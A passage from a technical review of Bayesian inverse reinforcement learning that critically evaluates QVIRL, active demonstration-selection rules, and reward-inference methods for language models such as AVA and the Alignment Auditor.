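| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

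QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, which scored slightly higher in both games, though the differences were within the error. Behavioural cloning did nearly as well in Pong. QVIRL's lead over AVRIL in Space Invaders was also within the error. AVRIL's large error in Pong suggests that some of its runs learned to play and others failed.

QVIRL's clearest advantage is in predicting the expert's actions, but its predictions were still poor. Pong and Space Invaders both have six actions in their standard versions, so guessing uniformly gives a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the table shows averages per action, every method did worse than guessing. A policy can predict the expert's moves poorly and still win at Pong, because many individual moves make little difference to the score. But a learner with well-calibrated uncertainty should spread its predictions over several actions when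 the expert's choice is unclear. QVIRL's figure of −5.19 in Space Invaders suggests that it often put high probability on the wrong action.

Part of QVIRL's lead also comes from averaging over uncertain Q-values, which makes its predictions less extreme. The other methods treat a single set of scores as exact. Dividing those scores by a constant fitted to separate data would be a simple way to make their predictions less extreme too, but the results don't show how much of QVIRL's lead would then remain.

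Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor. Bajgar and colleagues followed the evaluation procedure of the IQ-Learn experiments, in which the learner could play the games during training, so QVIRL may have been able to play them too.

QVIRL learns from the expert's individual actions and trains its image-processing layers together with the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels, which is true only in this narrower sense. Bayesian REX had already inferred a posterior over rewards from Atari screens in 2020, but it needs ranked trajectories and trains its image features beforehand.

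### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Active learning tests the uncertainty estimates more directly than a policy's score does. If the estimates are high where they should be low, the learner will request demonstrations that provide little new information.

In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues used grids with sampled posteriors to compare several rules for choosing where the next demonstration should start. Reward EIG picks the start that should give the most information about the reward. ActiveVaR, an earlier method, picks the start from which the apprentice might be losing the most return. PAC-EIG picks the start that should give the most information about whether the apprentice's action in each state is close enough to the best one.

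On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting squares, the best rule was a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice visits often. With this rule, the apprentice's policy was optimal by the 50th query. Reward EIG and ActiveVaR did worse because they also queried squares that hardly affect the policy from those two starts. On an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, all these rules did about equally well.

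Bajgar and colleagues also proved that PAC-EIG eventually finds a policy that is probably close to optimal. With A actions and S states, the expected number of queries is at most

$$\frac{4\ln(3)\, A^3 (A-1)^4 S^2}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

where ε is the allowed loss of return and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. For the 10 × 10 grid, with ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 9 trillion queries, while the experiment needed about 50. The theorem is useful mainly because it rules out getting stuck forever, as an older heuristic did in the "jail" square.

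*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, also examined what to request from the expert. A whole trajectory was more useful than a single isolated action. But isolated actions were more useful when the learner could request as many of them as a trajectory contains, because the learner could choose each one separately. The better option therefore depends on how much of the expert's time each type of request takes.

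Each paper mentions in one sentence that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for active learning. Neither gives figures, so the evidence was weak until the 2026 experiments measured the problem.

Those experiments used random grids and let the learner request up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each, chosen by Reward EIG. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about ten requests. Reward EIG needs a distribution over Q-values, which AVRIL lacks, so Bajgar and colleagues sampled rewards from AVRIL's posterior and solved the planning problem for each one. This brings back the inner loop and would be impractical in a large environment.

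Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL stalls because its uncertainty doesn't change enough as new data arrive. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the width of AVRIL's posterior depends on λ, not on the number of observations. If a learner's uncertainty about a state never shrinks, it can't detect when it has queried that state enough.

QVIRL may not save time on grids this small. In the 2025 experiments, collecting 1,000 ValueWalk samples on the 10 × 10 grid took about five minutes on one processor thread, which is within the range of QVIRL training times. QVIRL should be faster in larger environments, where sampling becomes much slower.

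The only such test of active learning is on Lunar Lander. QVIRL started with one full demonstration and then requested ten-step segments, choosing each starting state from 100 candidates. It learned much faster with either Reward EIG or ActiveVaR than with random requests. The experiment left out AVRIL and ensembles of simpler models, so it doesn't show that this gain requires QVIRL's posterior. A learner that overstated all its uncertainties by a similar factor might choose many of the same starting states.

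The candidates came from states that the expert had visited, so the learner could not query the expert about situations the expert normally avoids, where an apprentice that makes mistakes may end up. The method also needs an expert who can take over from any chosen state, which Bajgar and colleagues arranged by modifying the simulator.

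## Bayesian reward inference for language models

A written answer to a question is also a demonstration, and training a language model to imitate such answers is behavioural cloning. Some researchers instead try to infer a reward from text, to train models with it or to identify the objective behind an existing model's behaviour.

### What changes when the demonstrations are text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From r to Q* (2024) describes the usual decision process for text generation. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and each transition appends that token to the text. Because transitions aren't random, chance can't distort the implied reward. The learner also knows which state every untried token would have led to.

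This is true only while the model writes alone. In a conversation, the next state also depends on the other person's reply. *ArCHer* (2024), a method for training models over several turns, therefore keeps a transition function and an external environment.

In single-turn writing, the main obstacle is size. GPT-2, a small language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, too many for any planner to list. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common alternative, which switches between adjusting the reward to favour the demonstrations over the model's own responses and training the model on that reward. This still requires new samples and more training whenever the reward changes. The networks are also far too large for a sampler like ValueWalk, which took hours with at most 916 weights.

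Potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even when the dynamics are known. Suppose a two-token response earns 0 for its first token and 1 for its second, and γ is 1. Setting the potential Φ to 1 after the first token and 0 elsewhere changes these rewards to 1 and 0 without changing the writer's behaviour. We therefore can't tell from demonstrations alone which part of a response earned the reward.

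### AVRIL's objective for text

Cai, Yuan, Shi and Lin adapted AVRIL to language models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adds two output layers to one language model:

| Part of AVRIL | Counterpart in AVA |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | The next token |
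| Q-network | A layer that gives a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary |
| Reward network | A layer that gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each token |

Most reward models for text score only the complete response. AVA gives each token its own reward distribution and scales the outputs by the model's attention to each position. AVA-d, the version for single demonstrations, sums AVRIL's three terms over tokens. The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning objective.

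To reuse a trained language model, AVA can also compute Q-values from the model's token probabilities. It passes them through a softmax with an adjustable temperature and takes the logarithm. If p_t is the softmax output for the token at position t, the implied reward is

$$r_t = \log p_t - \gamma \log p_{t+1}$$

Oddly, this formula can give a token a high reward just because the next token is improbable. With γ = 1, a token with p = 0.5 has an implied reward of 0 if the next token also has p = 0.5, but 3.9 if the next token has p = 0.01. If the model predicts every recorded token with near certainty, all the implied rewards are close to zero, a weakness AVRIL shares.

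Because the dynamics are known, AVA could in principle fix this by applying the prior to untried tokens. But computing the implied reward of each untried token takes another run of the network on the extended text, so covering GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take about 50,000 runs per position. AVA uses only the tokens in the data.

A second version, AVA-p, learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It also pushes the mean reward at the chosen response's last token above the mean reward at the rejected response's last token.

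The derivation of AVA-p starts from the log-probability of not producing the rejected response. If that response has 20 tokens with probability 0.5 each, this is about log(1 − 10⁻⁶), which is so close to zero that the term would have almost no effect. AVA-p instead subtracts the log-probability of the rejected response, which has a much stronger effect, so its objective no longer closely approximates the ELBO it came from.

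### AVA's results

Cai and colleagues first tested how often the learned reward was higher for the response people had chosen. They trained two small models, GPT-2 (117 million weights) and BART (140 million), on three sets of human preferences. One baseline, Bradley–Terry, uses the same kind of ranking likelihood as Bayesian REX. The other, Preference Transformer, also gives rewards to parts of a response. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

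| Dataset and model | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA-p | AVA-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, GPT-2 | 70.02 | 70.26 | 70.27 | 70.54 |
| Harmless, BART | 68.96 | 71.32 | 72.30 | 70.36 |
| Helpful, GPT-2 | 69.39 | 71.37 | 72.37 | 69.75 |
| Helpful, BART | 67.56 | 72.37 | 74.84 | 69.15 |
| Summary, GPT-2 | 59.27 | 59.31 | 61.79 | 62.06 |
| Summary, BART | 59.27 | 56.91 | 64.31 | 59.00 |

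AVA-p's lead over the better baseline ranges from 0.01 to 5.04 points. According to its checklist, the paper includes no measures of variation or significance tests, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

AVA-d did best in two of the six cases, although it saw only the chosen responses. This result would be important if it were reliable, but some of the reported accuracies are probably copying errors. AVA-d's accuracies match those of a variant of AVA-p to two decimals in five of the six cases, even though that variant also learned from comparisons. Two other variants also match each other in five cases. The results for AVA-d and for the contribution of each component are therefore unreliable.

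Next, they used the rewards to train Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning. Against a model trained on the Bradley–Terry reward, the model trained on AVA-p's reward won 9.2% of comparisons and lost 9.1% on harmlessness, won 1.8% and lost 1.0% on helpfulness, and won 18.5% and lost 15.2% on summaries. The rest were ties.

AVA can also train the language model directly. Using preference pairs, it produced a model that scored within 1.2 points of one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method. On general instructions, AVA-d won 58.1% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and lost 34.7%. On mathematics, it tied with a version of DPO that builds its preference pairs from demonstrations.

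All these tests measure the mean reward or the quality of the responses. The standard deviations don't affect the reinforcement learning stage, which uses only the mean. Cai and colleagues don't test whether the standard deviations are accurate, and AVA uses the same consistency term that made AVRIL's standard deviations so unreliable.

Two of the four researchers later applied the same objective to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one (*X-KD*; Cai and Yuan, 2026). Their teacher had 780 million weights, and their students had 77 million and 250 million. Adding the reward terms to a standard distillation method improved its scores on summaries, translation and arithmetic by at most 0.19 points. They acknowledge that performance is sensitive to λ. The teacher had learned its tasks by supervised fine-tuning, so there was no known reward to compare with the inferred one.

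### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues use a language model as the expert and try to recover the reward that trained it. They trained several models, with 70 million to 8 billion weights, to be less toxic through reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they collected one completion from before this training and one from after it, and treated the later one as preferred. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000.

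The reward and the likelihood have the same form as in Bayesian REX, with whole completions in place of trajectories. The reward of a completion o is R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal activations. The odds in favour of the later completion o⁺ over the earlier completion o⁻ are exp(α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))), where α is a fixed scale.

This form of likelihood suits the experiment because the reinforcement learning penalized moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength c, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each completion by exp(r/c) and rescales. Given one completion from each model, the odds that o⁺ came from the trained one are then exp((r(o⁺) − r(o⁻))/c), which has the same form as the likelihood. The match is only approximate in practice because training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

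The prior on θ is Gaussian, and the approximate posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, found by maximising the ELBO. The likelihood depends directly on θ, so more data can narrow this posterior, unlike AVRIL's. But it covers very few of the model's weights, and the rest stay fixed. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activations per token, so the posterior covers 2,048 of its roughly 1.2 billion weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, it covers 4,096.

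| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Log-determinant of posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The inferred reward clearly separates toxic from harmless text, especially with the larger model. The calibration figures are harder to interpret. On the toxicity task with the 1B model, Bou and colleagues report a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.053 for pairs. The squared gap is at least 0.25 for each wrong prediction, so an accuracy of 75.2% implies a score of at least 0.062. The two figures must therefore use different definitions or different pairs.

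### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's spread by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the log variances. On the toxicity task with the 1B model, the log-determinant was −196 after a single-round run and −897 after five rounds. They interpret this as a large reduction in ambiguity about the reward.

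With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the data into rounds does not change the final posterior. If the single-round run used all the data, the gap between −196 and −897 comes from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of it, the gap may just come from the extra data.

The log-determinant also depends on the number of weights. Dividing −897 by 2,048 gives an average log-variance of −0.44, or a typical variance of 0.65. The 8B model's typical variance is 0.73, so its posterior is wider per weight, although Bou and colleagues interpret its lower log-determinant as a sign that the reward is easier to identify. If the prior variance was 1, most weights are still fairly uncertain in both models.

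Treating the weights as independent can hide ambiguity. Suppose two features are always equal, so the data constrain only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add a precision of 100 to the sum, each weight's true posterior variance is 0.50, because the difference between them remains unknown. The best independent Gaussians have variances of 0.01. A language model's activations are often correlated, so the approximate posterior could shrink a lot while much of the ambiguity remains.

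Bou and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty helps detect unusual text. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance of the reward distinguished completions of these prompts from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean reward and about 0.56 for the toxicity classifier. The variance could therefore help in deciding when not to trust the reward.

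It is weaker evidence that the variance measures uncertainty about the reward correctly. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. With independent weights, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R(o)) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\varphi_i(o)^2$$

The features have zero mean over the training data, so this variance is a weighted squared distance from the average training text. Even the prior would give unusual texts a high variance. The published comparison doesn't include a plain distance measure, so it doesn't show how much the posterior adds.

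### Training on the inferred reward

The most convincing test used the mean inferred reward to retrain the original model. The model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its completions were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. Each curve is an average of five runs.

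This is better evidence than AVA's win rates that a method can recover a useful reward, because the true reward was known. However, it tests only the mean reward. One could test the variance by lowering the reward where the variance is high and seeing whether this prevents the failure in the first round.

### Related work and the missing reference posterior

Other researchers estimate uncertainty for a small part of a reward model trained on human preferences. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) fits a Gaussian posterior over a small set of weights added to the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates uncertainty for only about 512 weights in the last layer and uses it to choose which comparisons to request from people.

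*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four such methods, including a Bayesian last layer and two kinds of ensemble, on models with up to 32 billion weights. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but not all. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most.

*RewardUQ* evaluates uncertainty by comparing predicted preference probabilities, and bounds on them, with human choices. Its calibration measure penalises a bound only when it falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 1 would get a perfect score. The paper therefore also uses a ranking score that favours confident, correct predictions. Neither measure shows whether the spread matches the true posterior.

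Several recent methods infer rewards from text demonstrations without computing a posterior. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns a reward over a few features of a response by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the language model's own samples. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers rewards for the steps of an expert's written reasoning. Both rewards can be useful, but neither method is designed to show which other rewards would explain the same text.

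*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that lowering rewards where they are uncertain helps only if the uncertainty estimates are calibrated. The published experiments with AVA, the Alignment Auditor and *RewardUQ* don't compare the uncertainty estimates with a sampled posterior. A comparison of this kind exposed AVRIL's errors on small grids.

Such a test looks feasible for the Alignment Auditor. With a linear reward, a Gaussian prior and a preference likelihood, the posterior has only one peak, which suits HMC. Evaluating the likelihood for 10,000 pairs and 2,048 features takes about 20 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The result would be exact only for the last layer, with the activations held fixed. No comparable reference is available for AVA's token-level rewards, because a full posterior would have to cover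 every possible continuation of the text.
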